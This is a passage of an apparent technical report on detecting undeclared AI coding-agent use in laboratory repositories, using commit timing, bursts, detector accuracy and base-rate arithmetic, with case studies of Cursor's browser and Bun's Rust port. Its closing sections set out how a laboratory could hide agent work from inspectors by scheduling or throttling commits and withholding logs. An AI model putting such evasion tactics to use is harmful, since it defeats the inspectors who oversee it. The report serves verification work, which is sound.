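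The size of the fall will also depend on what the agreement prohibits. If it bans agents but allows autocomplete, staff would keep some of the benefit of AI. By Demirer and colleagues' estimates, commits would then fall by half, from 2.8 to 1.4 times the rate without AI.

A second group of staff makes the test more convincing, because a conference deadline or holiday could hide or imitate the effect in a simple comparison of March with February. Suppose the agreement bans agents from research but not from product development, and both divisions of a laboratory averaged 40 pull requests per person per month in the quarter before the ban. In the quarter after, the product division averages 42 and the research division 38. If research would otherwise have grown as product development did, its output is about 10 per cent lower than it would have been without the ban. That fall is smaller than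 even the lowest estimate, so the inspector should ask how the researchers kept up their output.

This comparison assumes that the two divisions would have followed the same trend without the ban. It also fails if the product division's agents start doing the researchers' work, so the inspector should look for product staff who suddenly start contributing to research repositories.

A laboratory could have innocent reasons for steady output. Staff may have merged work in March that agents finished in February. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* describes a company where nine in ten pull requests took less than about 66 hours from first commit to completion, even when delays were at their worst. A backlog like that would clear within days, although a laboratory with slower reviews might need a month or more. Staff may also have moved from other teams, worked longer hours or started splitting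 their work into smaller pull requests. Or the agents may never have contributed much. The inspector can check this by seeing whether output rose when the laboratory first adopted them.

The inspector can also check spending on AI. At the same company, the monthly cost of using Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. At the April rate, a laboratory with 500 developers would spend about $428,000 a month, and most of that spending should end when the laboratory stops using agents. A laboratory that runs its own models may not receive a bill, so the inspector would need its computing logs instead. If pull requests and computing use both continue at their February levels, a backlog or longer hours could explain the pull requests but not the computing use.

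## Trying the tests on projects known to be built by agents

Some programmers say that agents wrote their projects. An inspector can try her tests on these projects to learn what agent work looks like when nobody is hiding it. Two large examples from 2026 are a web browser by the coding-tool company Cursor and a new version of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a browser. A smaller example is one developer's three-day burst of pull requests in 2025.

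### Cursor's browser

In January 2026, Cursor announced that its agents had built a web browser, FastRender, from scratch. Wilson Lin, the engineer behind the project, wrote in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that the agents ran for close to a week and produced over a million lines of code in 1,000 files. Planning agents divided the project into tasks, and hundreds of worker agents completed them and pushed their changes to a shared branch. Lin told Willison (2026), in *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, that he could stop a run once it had started but not steer it.

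In the interview, Lin recalled that at the project's peak about 2,000 agents were running at once and making, "I believe, thousands of commits per hour". But *Towards self-driving codebases*, a later post by Lin, puts the peak at about 1,000 commits an hour and says most runs peaked at several hundred agents.

The numbers of agents are probably compatible, because Lin told Willison that each machine ran about 300 agents and that he had divided the browser among several machines. Seven such machines would have run about 2,000 agents.

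The commit rates are harder to reconcile. Willison reported nearly 30,000 commits in the public repository, which is fewer than 180 an hour if the agents made them all in one week. The agents would have reached 30,000 in 30 hours at 1,000 an hour, or in 15 hours at 2,000, so neither rate can have lasted long. The written figure is more credible because Lin hedged the spoken one, but he may have been describing one machine in the post and all of them in the interview. Anyone could check the rates by counting the repository's commits hour by hour, but nobody appears to have published such a count.

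The difference hardly matters for the burst test. Even 1,000 commits an hour is one every 3.6 seconds, which is far too fast for one person writing new code and would be very fast for a large team.

The repository recorded only a small part of what the agents did. Lin reports 10 million tool calls, which are actions such as reading a file or running a command. If all 30,000 commits came from the same week, the agents made more than 300 tool calls per commit.

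The output was also less finished than its volume suggests. *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (2026) reported that none of about 100 recent commits compiled cleanly. Lin says he allowed this on purpose because requiring every commit to be correct had slowed the whole system, and other agents soon fixed small errors. Willison built and ran the browser a few days after the announcement, once Cursor had added instructions.

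Cursor's other long runs were on a similar scale. ZenML, a software company that keeps a database of AI projects, lists three that were still under way. The average number of lines per commit is the final number of lines divided by the number of commits.

| Project | Commits | Lines of code | Average lines per commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java language server (helps editors check Java code) | 7,400 | 550,000 | 74 |
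| Windows 7 emulator | 14,600 | 1.2 million | 82 |
| Copy of Excel | 12,000 | 1.6 million | 133 |

These averages suggest that the projects grew large through thousands of moderately sized commits, so an inspector who looked only for enormous commits could miss most of the work. The averages are not exact measures of commit size, because agents may have rewritten the same lines many times.

### The port of Bun

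*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) gives a much fuller account of agent work. Jarred Sumner created Bun and now works for Anthropic, which bought the project in December 2025. In May 2026 he used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun's 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig to Rust. The work took 11 days and 6,778 commits.

Sumner ran about 50 workflows, each a loop in which one agent wrote or fixed code, at least two others looked for mistakes, and another applied the corrections. At the peak, about 64 agents worked at once. Sumner monitored them on most days, read their output, and told Claude to change a workflow when it went wrong. He intervened far more than Lin did, yet both projects reached many hundreds of commits an hour. An inspector could not tell from the commit rate alone which project had run without human direction.

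Bun published an hour-by-hour chart of the 6,502 non-merge commits. It is detailed enough for most of the timing tests. The results below are calculated from it in Pacific time, the time zone where Sumner works.

The busiest eight-hour period on weekdays, from 16:00 to midnight, contains 2,790 of 6,275 commits, a working-hours share of 44 per cent. That is only about 1.3 standard deviations below the human average of 60 per cent. Without Wednesday 6 May, when the agents made 3,806 commits, the share rises to 52 per cent, well within the human range.

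The circular statistic R is about 0.15 for the weekday commits, less than half the 0.33 for the person in the earlier illustration. The Rayleigh test still overwhelmingly rejects the hypothesis that activity is evenly spread, but with so many commits, its p-value is not evidence of human work.

The weekend share is even more misleading. Only 227 commits, or 3.5 per cent, fell on Saturday or Sunday, while an even spread over the chart's ten days would have put about a fifth of them there. By this test the agents look like office workers, but they made at least one commit in every hour of that Sunday.

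The gap tests detect this continuous activity. The chart never has more than four empty hours in a row. For about 96 hours, from just after midnight on Sunday 10 May until the last commit early on Thursday 14 May, successive commits were never more than four hours apart. Even 60 hours of this would be hard to attribute to one person. In at least eight of the nine full noon-to-noon days, the longest gap was under five hours.

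*Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, an unsigned analysis of the port's history, gives a longest gap of 6.15 hours, which doesn't fit Bun's chart. It also counts 2,906 commits on 6 May instead of 3,806. Nearly all of that difference arises because it starts each day at midnight UTC, which is 17:00 in California. An inspector comparing two analyses should first check that their days start at the same time.

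### Bursts and change size in the port

The burst test also gives a clear result. *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN* found a median of 9 seconds between commits, with 73 per cent of intervals under 30 seconds. The busiest hour on Bun's chart has 695 commits, or one every 5.2 seconds.

The mean interval between commits was 2.1 minutes, and the median was 9 seconds. If the commits had arrived at random at that average rate, the median would have been about 87 seconds, so they were very bursty. Parallel work didn't smooth out the bursts, because Bun's agents were not independent. They worked through shared lists of errors, and the workflows started and stopped in groups. Sumner adds that one slow search command could freeze the machine's disk for minutes, which held up every agent at once.

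*Anthropic RUSTed the BUN* interprets the 9 seconds as roughly the time the model needed to write each change, which is probably wrong because many agents were committing in parallel. With 16 loops running at once, a commit every 9 seconds means each loop committed about once every two and a half minutes. The inspector can use the interval between commits to rule out one person at a keyboard, but she can't measure an agent's speed from it without knowing how many agents were running.

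The port's commit sizes varied greatly. On 4 May, 18 commits between 07:00 and 16:00 added 757,642 lines, an average of about 42,000 each. Three of them added 251,616 lines within one hour, more than three times the peak writing speed of 1,300 lines a minute that Sumner reports, so the agents had probably written much of the code earlier. On 6 May, when the agents made most of their commits, the average commit added only 91 lines. A test based on commit size would have flagged 4 May but might have missed 6 May.

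The commits' time zones are another clue. *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN* reports that 6,667 commits had a UTC offset of zero, while 88 had the Pacific offset that Sumner's commits usually have. It treats the 88 as human decisions and the rest as Claude's. This is plausible for agents running on a cloud machine, but the offset shows only how the clock was set. An agent on Sumner's laptop would also have had the Pacific offset, and Sumner made most of his decisions by instructing Claude, which needn't have produced a commit with his offset.

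### A three-day burst by one developer

Both projects used far more agents than most developers do. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) reports a smaller case, in which a developer using an agent submitted as many pull requests in three days as in the previous three years. That is about 365 times the developer's earlier daily average.

This comparison usefully takes the developer's own past as the baseline, but a ratio like this depends on how active the developer was before. Someone who had opened three pull requests in three years could match that total in an ordinary week without an agent. An inspector would need the underlying counts and the size and content of the pull requests before treating such a jump as strong evidence.

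### The tests side by side

"No data" in the table means no published figure was found. The port's figure in the output row is Sumner's estimate that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

| Test | Cursor's browser | Port of Bun | Three-day burst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working-hours share | No data | 44% | No data |
| Weekend share | No data | 3.5% | No data |
| Longest stretch without a gap of over four hours | No data | About 96 hours | No data |
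| Median interval between commits | No data | 9 seconds | No data |
| Commits in the busiest hour | About 1,000, or "thousands" | 695 | No data |
| Change size | No data for individual commits | About 42,000 lines on average in the first 18 commits, 91 on the busiest day | No data |
| Output | Over a million lines in about a week | Three engineer-years in 11 days | Three years' pull requests in three days |

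In the port, the tests for bursts and missing rest gave strong signals of agent work, the working-hours share gave a weak one, and the weekend share wrongly suggested human work. Averaging the four results would have weakened the evidence from the first two.

The output row shows the largest departures from human work, but its figures aren't equally reliable. Sumner's estimate implies that the port went about 100 times as fast as one engineer would have. He works for the company that sells the model, so he had an interest in that comparison, and nobody can rerun the project by hand to check it. The port was also unusually suitable for agents because they had a complete program to translate and a test suite with over a million checks to catch their errors, and AI research seldom has either.

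The headcount formula would have missed the port if the inspector had counted pull requests, because the whole port was a single pull request and an ordinary developer might open 21 a month. Counting commits or lines would have revealed it immediately. If she counts pull requests, she should therefore also check for any enormous ones.

### If only the final merge survived

Sumner squash-merged the port, so its thousands of commits became one commit on Bun's main branch. Vanek, in *Bun's million-line Rust rewrite is now mainline*, reports that Sumner merged it at 08:09 UTC on 14 May (01:09 in California) and that it added 1,009,257 lines across 2,188 files. Vanek also gives the number of commits as 30, far below every other count. michaellady (2026), in *How Bun PR #30412 (claude/phase-a-port) ports Zig to Rust*, warns that the commit count on the pull request's GitHub page is misleading,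 which may explain Vanek's error.

Someone with only the main branch could not test the agents' hours, gaps or bursts, because she would see just one commit in the middle of the night. That is no more suspicious than any other late commit. The number of commits wouldn't help either, since *Rust port lands fixes across server, HTTP, and build* (2026) lists only 11 in Bun's repository for that day.

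The squash also hid much of the work. In Bun's hourly chart, the separate commits add about 1.78 million lines, but the final merge adds only about 1.01 million. The agents had therefore replaced, moved or deleted roughly 770,000 of the lines they added. Michaellady, who prepared the analysis with the help of research agents, also found 32 side branches and at least 49 commits that undid earlier work, none of which appear on the main branch. Before the merge, another commit had removed the porting guide and the notes on known faults.

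Only the size test would still give a strong signal. Once the inspector had ruled out imported or copied code, she could ask who wrote the million lines and how.

The number of deleted lines is almost no evidence of whether an agent was involved, because a person can delete old files with one command. *Anthropic's Bun Rust rewrite merged at speed of AI* describes a follow-up pull request to remove more than 600,000 lines of the old Zig code. GitHub automatically flagged the pull request as "AI slop" and closed it.

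Other records would help more. GitHub kept the port's original commits with the pull request, so outsiders could analyse them after the merge. The branch was called "claude/phase-a-port". Bun's test server had a separate log of test runs from 8 to 14 May. The agents also produced 690 million tokens (the small pieces of text that language models read and write), and Sumner puts the cost of the port at about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. About 190 developers would spend that much on Claude Code in a month at the April 2026 rate in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*. A laboratory that hosts its own code and runs its own models could delete or withhold all these records, but it would have to do so in several systems.

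Squashing would have had less effect on the three-day burst. If someone had squashed and merged each pull request separately, the main branch would still show one commit for each, dated at the merge. The inspector could lose the order and pace of the work inside each pull request, but would still see the jump in the number of pull requests.

### Why these projects are easy cases

These cases became well known because they were extreme and people openly said that agents had done the work. Cursor and Anthropic sell coding agents and had a commercial reason to run many at once and publicise the result. A laboratory under inspection might use fewer agents, give them smaller tasks, and have its staff commit the results. Success on FastRender or Bun therefore can't show how often the tests would detect agents there. It also can't show how often they would wrongly flag people, since neither project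 provides a comparable group working without agents.

Another browser from the same month suggests how quickly the signals could shrink. *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (Willison, 2026) describes a developer who, annoyed by the excitement over FastRender, built a browser with a single Codex agent. It could also display web pages, but it took three days and 20,000 lines of code, compared with about 1.6 million lines for FastRender. That is still a lot for one person to type in three days, but one person directing one agent could easily have kept ordinary hours and divided the work into ordinary commits. An inspector whose thresholds were based on FastRender or Bun would probably have missed it.

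## How often a flagged commit is really an agent's

A test that catches agents can still be wrong about most of the commits it flags if agent commits are rare, because even a low error rate across thousands of human commits produces many false flags. To estimate how likely a flagged commit is to be an agent's, an inspector needs to know how often the test errs and how common agent commits are.

### Base rate, precision, recall and AUC

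Suppose a repository has 1,000 commits and agents made 100 of them. The base rate (the true share of agent commits) is 10 per cent. A detector flags 80 commits, 50 of which are agent commits. Its precision (the share of flagged commits that are agent commits) is 50 out of 80, or 62.5 per cent. Its recall (the share of all agent commits that it flags) is 50 out of 100, or 50 per cent. It also flags 30 of the 900 human commits, a false positive rate of 3.3 per cent.

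Most detectors give each commit a score, and the inspector chooses the threshold above which to flag it. Lowering the threshold catches more agent commits and usually flags more human ones too. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (ROC AUC) measures how well the scores separate the two groups across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen agent commit scores higher than a randomly chosen human one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

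AUC compares one agent commit with one human commit, so it doesn't depend on how many there are of each, but precision does. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, warn that ROC plots can mislead when one class is rare, because people misinterpret specificity. Here, specificity is the share of human commits that the detector doesn't flag. At 94 per cent specificity, it would wrongly flag 600 of every 10,000 human commits, which could outnumber the agent commits it correctly flags if those are rare.

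### A test with the signatures removed

Horikawa and colleagues measured all of these quantities on public code. Their 7.8 million commits came from 1,226 repositories and included work by Claude Code, the Copilot agent, Cursor, Devin and Jules. They identified agent commits by signatures, such as an agent's account name or a co-author line. After filtering out bots, they counted commits without a signature as human. They then masked the signatures, trained detectors to recognise agent commits without them, and tested the detectors on repositories that were not in the training data. Agents had made 5.9 per cent of the 2.7 million commits in the main test.

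| Detector | AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in the message and the code (TF-IDF) | 0.859 | 0.332 | 0.497 |
| Words in the message only (TF-IDF) | 0.859 | 0.320 | 0.534 |
| 32 measures of the message and the change (XGBoost) | 0.792 | 0.184 | 0.473 |
| Words in the code only (TF-IDF) | 0.716 | 0.146 | 0.388 |

TF-IDF gives more weight to words that are frequent in one commit but rare elsewhere, and XGBoost combines many small decision trees. The most precise detector, in the top row, ranked an agent commit above a human one 86 per cent of the time. But two thirds of the commits it flagged were written by humans, and it missed half of the agent commits. OpenAI's gpt-6-sol, a large language model, did about as well as XGBoost on a smaller sample of 4,000 commits.

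A high weighted F1 score is weak evidence that a detector works when most commits are human. The F1 score combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, and the weighted version averages the scores for agent and human commits in proportion to the size of each group. The detector in the top row has a weighted F1 of 0.919, but one that never flagged anything would score about 0.912 on the same commits, because 94 per cent of them are human. If a vendor quotes a weighted F1 score, an inspector should therefore ask for the precision at a realistic base rate.

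### The same detector at different base rates

In an illustrative set of 10,000 commits with an agent share of 5.9 per cent, agents made 590 commits and people made 9,410. With a recall of 0.497, the detector flags 293 of the agent commits. A precision of 0.332 means that it also flags about 590 human commits, which is a false positive rate of 6.3 per cent. The table shows the effect of the base rate by keeping recall and the false positive rate fixed and changing only the share of agent commits.

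| Agent share | Agent commits flagged | Human commits flagged | Precision | Agent share of unflagged commits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 621 | 7% | 0.5% |
| 5.9% | 293 | 590 | 33% | 3% |
| 30% | 1,491 | 439 | 77% | 19% |
| 80% | 3,976 | 125 | 97% | 68% |

The flag's precision is 97 per cent, but the inspector would have been right 80 per cent of the time if she had called every commit an agent's. A missing flag is poor evidence of human work, since agents made 68 per cent of the unflagged commits. In every row, a flag multiplies the odds that an agent made the commit by about 8 (0.497 divided by 0.063). That is useful evidence, but if the starting odds are very low, a flagged commit is still unlikely to be an agent's.

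Horikawa and colleagues saw this in real data when they trained a detector on commits from June 2025 and left it unchanged for the next 14 months. Its precision for Claude Code rose from 2.8 to 32 per cent because Claude Code's share of the test commits grew from 0.3 to 10.8 per cent. The detector itself hadn't improved, and its AUC stayed between 0.67 and 0.78.

The same arithmetic applies to timing. Suppose an inspector flags any commit that follows the previous one more quickly than 99 per cent of human commits do. This sets the false positive rate at 1 per cent, but she doesn't know what share of agent commits the test catches. If it caught 15 per cent (an invented figure), 48 per cent of flagged commits would be agents' work where agents made 5.9 per cent of all commits, and 13 per cent would be where they made 1 per cent.

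### Estimating the base rate

Published base rates vary with the choice of projects. *a year of ai disclosure in critical packages* (2026) counts commits with an agent author or a known AI co-author in two sets of open-source projects. In 15 projects chosen by the analyst firm RedMonk, these made up 0.54 per cent of commits, and two projects supplied 71 of the 94. In a set of packages that much other software depends on, the share was 3.57 per cent. If the detector in the illustration kept its error rates, its precision would be about 4 per cent in RedMonk's projects and 23 per cent in the other set.

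A laboratory that denies using agents presents a harder problem, because the inspector and the laboratory disagree about the base rate. Nearly every flag will seem correct to the inspector if she starts by assuming that agents made 80 per cent of the commits, and mistaken if she starts by believing the laboratory.

She can avoid assuming a base rate by estimating it from the total number of flags. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, did this for 31 million Python functions on GitHub. If d is the share of items flagged, t is the recall and f is the false positive rate, the estimated AI share is

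y = (d − f) / (t − f).

In the illustration, the detector flagged 883 of 10,000 commits, so d is 8.83 per cent. With t at 49.7 per cent and f at 6.27 per cent, y is 5.9 per cent, which is the true share. The formula gives the inspector a total to compare with the laboratory's declaration, but it doesn't identify which commits are an agent's.

The estimate depends heavily on the false positive rate, f. If f were actually 5 per cent, the same 883 flags would imply an agent share of 8.6 per cent. If it were 8 per cent, they would imply a share of 2 per cent, and above 8.83 per cent the estimate would be negative. An error of two or three percentage points in f could therefore account for most of the inspector's estimate.

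Daniotti and colleagues measured their error rates on a test set they built themselves. They collected functions written by people, mostly in 2018, asked one language model to describe each function, and asked another to write a new function from the description. Their detector separated the human functions from the AI ones with an AUC of 0.964. Horikawa and colleagues obtained only 0.716 from code alone, probably because they used real commits, in which agents often edit a few lines of existing code and some supposedly human work contains AI code. Error rates measured on a constructed test set may therefore be lower than those in a laboratory's repository.

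Their estimate of the AI share for American developers was about zero in 2020, which is reassuring because AI coding tools were not yet widely available. An inspector can do the same check by running her detector on the laboratory's own commits from 2020. Nearly every flag would be false, so the share of commits flagged estimates the detector's false positive rate on that laboratory's code.

### Why error rates change

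A false positive rate from 2020 may not hold in 2026, because the detectors rely on habits that change. Horikawa and colleagues found that most of the signal came from the length of the commit message, followed by the size of the change. In the typical repository, the median message was 73 words for Claude Code and 10 for humans. A detector that used only the message's word count and the number of changed lines and files had an AUC of 0.789, almost the same as XGBoost with all 32 measures. When they removed the message measures, XGBoost's AUC fell to 0.645.

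They also paired each agent commit with a human one from the same repository, programming language and month, with a message and change of similar size. On these pairs, XGBoost's AUC for Claude Code fell from 0.786 to 0.543, barely better than chance, and TF-IDF's fell from 0.860 to 0.600. The matching changes which commits are in the test, so size may not explain the whole fall, but a person who writes long messages and makes large changes would be at risk of a false flag. A laboratory could also remove much of the signal by telling its agents to write shorter messages.

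Because these detectors ignored dates and times, none of their error rates applies to a test for night work or bursts.

Detectors also do worse on agents that weren't in their training data. When Horikawa and colleagues left Claude Code out of training, XGBoost's AUC for it was 0.702 and TF-IDF's was 0.524. For the Copilot agent, the figures were 0.706 and 0.630. XGBoost scored at least 0.893 on Cursor, Devin and Jules, but those tests had far fewer agent commits.

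The results were even worse at a fixed threshold. With a threshold chosen on the other agents, XGBoost caught only 0.5 per cent of Claude Code's 141,034 commits, and only 6.9 per cent of the commits it flagged were Claude Code's. Flagging commits at random would have been almost as precise, because Claude Code had made 6 per cent of the commits in that test. This is the study's most relevant test for an inspector, because an AI laboratory may well use agents that it has never released.

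Even a familiar agent can become harder to detect. The detector trained in June 2025 had an AUC for Copilot of 0.83 in July 2025, 0.61 in May 2026 and 0.78 in August 2026. Horikawa and colleagues suggest that Copilot's message templates were responsible. The share of Copilot's messages containing the line "Initial plan" fell from 26 per cent in February to 9 per cent in April, then recovered. Training on data up to July 2026 raised the August AUC for Claude Code from 0.705 to 0.752, but didn't clearly help with Copilot.

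Human commits changed too. Across 1,224 repositories, human commit messages were already longer in 2023–24 than in 2020–21, and they kept getting longer. The number of changed lines per file stayed nearly the same between those two periods, then rose in most repositories once agents were in use. Unsigned agent work may again explain part of that rise.

Because of this drift, detectors look more accurate when the comparison uses old human commits. When Horikawa and colleagues used human commits from 2023–24 instead of recent ones, XGBoost's AUC rose from 0.792 to 0.841. 2024 may be a reasonable baseline for a researcher's hours, but an inspector who measured a detector's false positives on commits from that year would probably find fewer than it produces on current ones, so that figure is better treated as a minimum.

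### Telling agents apart

Some published scores are much higher because they come from an easier task. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (Ghaleb, 2026) reports an F1 of 97.2 per cent on 33,580 pull requests, but its classifier only had to tell five agents apart. It had no human category, so it would have attributed any person's pull request to an agent. It also recognised only 57 per cent of the pull requests from Claude Code, the least common of the five.

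A later study, *AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026), added 6,618 pull requests submitted by people. On samples with roughly equal groups, it had an F1 of 0.91 for telling the five agents apart and 0.89 for telling agents from people. These scores are not directly comparable, because a random guess is right about 20 per cent of the time in the first task and half the time in the second. Both tasks were somewhat harder on unfamiliar repositories. With the agents in their natural proportions, the score for telling them apart by their text fell from 0.95 to 0.90. The score for telling agents from people by title and description alone fell from 0.85 to 0.81 when Ghaleb also limited the comparison to projects with both kinds of work.

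Agents are probably easier to tell from one another than from people because each has its own habits. Copilot opened 97 per cent of its pull requests with a commit called "Initial plan", and Codex wrote unusually short messages. People share no template, and some write much like agents.

The F1 of 0.89 also comes from a sample in which agents wrote half the pull requests. Suppose the detector correctly classifies 89 per cent of agents' pull requests and 89 per cent of people's. If agents wrote 5.9 per cent of pull requests, its precision would be 34 per cent, almost the same as in Horikawa and colleagues' main test.

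Signatures can leak into these results. In the fingerprinting study, the most important measure was the share of commit messages with more than one line. Ghaleb later found that co-author lines had inflated this share by turning one-line messages into longer ones. After AgenTag removed such lines, Devin's share of multi-line messages fell from 84 to 28 per cent. Both studies gave their classifiers the hour and weekday of submission, but neither reports timing among the strongest signals.

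The "human" labels also contain errors. In AgenTag, 334 of the 6,618 pull requests labelled human (5 per cent) carried an explicit sign of AI authorship. Among those that the detector scored above 0.9, the figure was 39 per cent, even though the detector had no access to those signs. Some apparent false positives are therefore correct. If a fifth of the 590 human commits flagged in the illustration were unsigned agent work, the precision would be 47 per cent instead of 33. Horikawa and colleagues don't know which way such errors bias their results, so an inspector can't assume that the true precision is higher.

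### Pooling commits by identity

One commit is weak evidence, but an identity may have hundreds of commits. Suppose an identity has 50, all by one person or all by an agent, and the detector has the same error rates as in the illustration. A person would have about 3 flagged commits and an agent about 25. If the commits are independent and the inspector suspects only identities with at least 12 flags, she would misjudge a given person or agent by chance less than once in a thousand cases.

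Research on human programmers shows how quickly pooling can help. In *Git Blame Who?*, Dauber, Caliskan and colleagues (2017) trained a classifier to recognise which of 106 GitHub programmers wrote a code fragment. The fragments averaged about five lines. The classifier was right about 70 per cent of the time on a single fragment. Averaging its probabilities over two fragments by the same person raised that to 95 per cent, and averaging over 15 raised it to 99 per cent. In a smaller group, averaging more than about 20 fragments added very little.

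An inspector shouldn't expect such large gains. When the classifier was wrong about a fragment, it usually spread its probabilities over many programmers, so errors on different fragments rarely supported the same wrong person. When the only choices are "person" and "agent", every error about a person's work counts towards "agent". Dauber and colleagues also had known samples from every programmer and, in these tests, knew that the true author was among them. They acknowledge that code specific to one task can inflate accuracy, because the classifier may recognise the task instead of the author.

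Differences between people are the bigger obstacle. Suppose a researcher writes long, careful messages, and the detector flags 30 per cent of her commits instead of 6 per cent. She would reach the threshold of 12 flags in 50 commits about 86 per cent of the time, and a threshold of 120 flags in 500 commits almost every time. More data would make the inspector more certain that she differs from the average person, but not that she uses an agent.

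The base-rate problem therefore also applies to identities. If a laboratory has 500 identities, of which 5 are agents and 10 are people like this researcher, the test would flag all 5 agents and about 9 of the people, so nearly two thirds of the flagged identities would not be agents. The test would also miss most identities that mix human and agent commits. If an agent made a fifth of the commits under a person's name, the inspector would expect the test to flag only 7 or 8 commits in 50.

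An analyst can reduce false suspicion by comparing each person's rate of flagged commits with that person's own 2024 rate for the same kind of task. Otherwise, a move from fixing bugs to building features could look like new use of agents. As with the timing tests, the analyst should resample whole weeks to get a realistic margin of error.

### What a flag justifies

If agents write 5.9 per cent of commits, a flagged commit is twice as likely to be a person's work as an agent's. The inspector can reasonably ask the author for earlier drafts, test results or an agent's session log, but she has no grounds to accuse anyone on the basis of a single flag.

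Inspectors can reasonably use scores to choose which commits to review. In the main test by Horikawa and colleagues, 31.6 per cent of the commits with the highest 1 per cent of XGBoost scores came from agents. An inspector with time to examine 100 commits out of 10,000 would find about 32 agent commits if she chose by score, and about 6 if she chose at random. This improvement depends on the laboratory's agents resembling those in the training data. For unfamiliar agents, Ghaleb recommends "triage rather than adjudication".

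She should also examine a random sample, because she can't work out how common agent commits are from the highest-scoring ones. If she could establish who or what made each of 300 randomly chosen commits, she could estimate an agent share of about 5.9 per cent with a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, without relying on the detector.

A finding needs confirmation from another source. If the laboratory has declared that it uses no agents, one commit tied to an agent by a session log or computing record contradicts the declaration, regardless of the detector's precision. A finding about the agents' share requires either a random sample like the one above or a false positive rate measured on the laboratory's recent human work. If the inspector has neither, she should report the range of shares that plausible error rates allow, even if it includes zero.

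## What throttling and scheduling do to the evidence

The tests described so far work best when agents' changes enter the repository as soon as the agents finish them. A laboratory can alter this by scheduling, which means choosing the hours when agent work enters the repository, or by throttling, which means limiting how much enters in a given period. Scheduling is a small burden on a laboratory, while throttling can be a large one. But commits in a repository full of agent work can also fall within human working hours when nobody is hiding anything.

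### Human hours without concealment

Agents that wait for instructions and finish quickly are active at much the same hours as the people who start and check their tasks. The same was true of more than a third of the busy older bots that Dey and colleagues examined.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* reports on a company that, by April 2026, labelled about 90 per cent of its pull requests as written by AI. Yet only 11 per cent of its developers' activity fell off-hours, up from 7 per cent in early 2025, and the average developer was active on 0.6 weekend days a month, up from 0.3. Management wanted developers to use AI, so the developers had no reason to disguise it.

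An inspector who tried to infer the agents' share from these hours would be badly wrong. Off-hours in the study are the 14 hours of the day furthest from a developer's usual time, so work spread evenly around the clock would be 58 per cent off-hours. If a is the share of activity that ran around the clock, and the rest stayed at 7 per cent, then

7 + a × (58 − 7) = 11,

so a is about 8 per cent. The study's activity figures include reviews and commits as well as pull requests, so the 8 and 90 per cent don't measure quite the same thing, but that can hardly explain so large a gap. The hours mostly show when people were working with the agents. Ordinary hours are therefore no sign of concealment, and they are no sign that a laboratory works without agents either.

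### What scheduling costs

Now suppose that agents finish work evenly through the day and night, and the laboratory lets it enter the repository only between 10:00 and 18:00. Work finished during those eight hours enters at once. Work finished during the other sixteen waits until 10:00, which takes eight hours on average. The average weekday delay is therefore

(16/24) × 8 ≈ 5.3 hours.

Weekends lengthen the delay. Work finished just after 18:00 on Friday waits 64 hours, until Monday morning, and the average delay over the whole week is about 15 hours.

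Delays of this length would not stand out. At the company studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, one in ten pull requests with a written human comment took longer than about 73 hours from first commit to completion in 2026. A laboratory could plausibly say that its reviewers were busy. The delay might not slow the research much either, because agents can build on one another's unfinished changes before those changes reach the official repository.

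The laboratory has to keep the delayed work somewhere. A second copy of the code, the agents' session logs and the test-run records would all show the true times, so the laboratory would have to withhold or alter those too.

Scheduling defeats most of the timing tests because nights and weekends go quiet and a larger share of changes falls within working hours, but it may leave other signs. If the scheduler releases all the waiting work at the start of the day, two thirds of a weekday's agent changes arrive in one burst. Releasing the work at a steady rate over the eight working hours avoids the burst but raises the average weekday delay from 5.3 to 8 hours.

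Scheduling agents to commit only in office hours may make a repository more regular than human projects are. None of the human projects that Claes and colleagues studied made more than 91 per cent of its commits in its busiest eight hours, whereas a repository with every commit inside an eight-hour working day would reach 100 per cent. The difference is less helpful when people and agents share a repository. If agents made half the commits, all in working hours, and people made 60 per cent of theirs in those hours, which is the human average, the combined share would be 80 per cent, less than two standard deviations above that average.

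Restricting the hours when the agents *run* is much more expensive. If they ran eight hours a day instead of 24, the laboratory would need three times as many running at once to finish the same weekday work, and about four times as many if they also stopped at weekends. The laboratory could recover some of the cost by using the idle chips for other jobs at night. It would have little reason to accept the remaining cost unless inspectors could see its computing records as well as its code.

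### What throttling costs

Scheduling changes when the work arrives but not how much of it there is. For a given month, the total number of lines changed is

total output = identities × changes per identity × average change size.

A laboratory that limits one factor has to raise another or accept less output. Suppose 500 people each submit 21 pull requests a month, averaging 250 lines each, which is close to the company's averages for early 2025. Together they produce about 2.6 million lines a month. If agents then double that output, it could appear in any of the four ways shown in the table.

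| Where the extra work appears | Identities | Pull requests per identity | Lines per pull request |
|---|---|---|---|
| More identities | 1,000 | 21 | 250 |
| More changes | 500 | 42 | 250 |
| Larger changes | 500 | 21 | 500 |
| More and larger changes | 500 | 30 | 350 |

Five hundred extra identities would not match the payroll. Doubling the number or size of changes would show up in the tests for output and size. The last row is harder to catch because the number and size of changes each rise by less than half, and a laboratory might explain each increase separately. But every row totals 5.25 million lines, so an inspector who also tracks total lines would see the doubling in every case. The laboratory can lower that total only by submitting less code or keeping some of it out of the repository.

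Submitting less code may not mean doing less research, however. Agents can try hundreds of ideas and submit only the one that worked. In the port of Bun, the final merge had about 770,000 fewer lines than the separate commits had added. A better training method might need only a few dozen lines. A limit on volume therefore restrains a laboratory that needs a lot of code more than one looking for a few good ideas, though the latter is probably the greater concern under a restriction on automated research.

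### The room below a limit

Suppose the inspector sets an alarm at 43 pull requests per person per month, the company's rate once AI wrote most of its code. If the laboratory's 500 people still produce 21 each without agents, the agents can add

500 × (43 − 21) = 11,000

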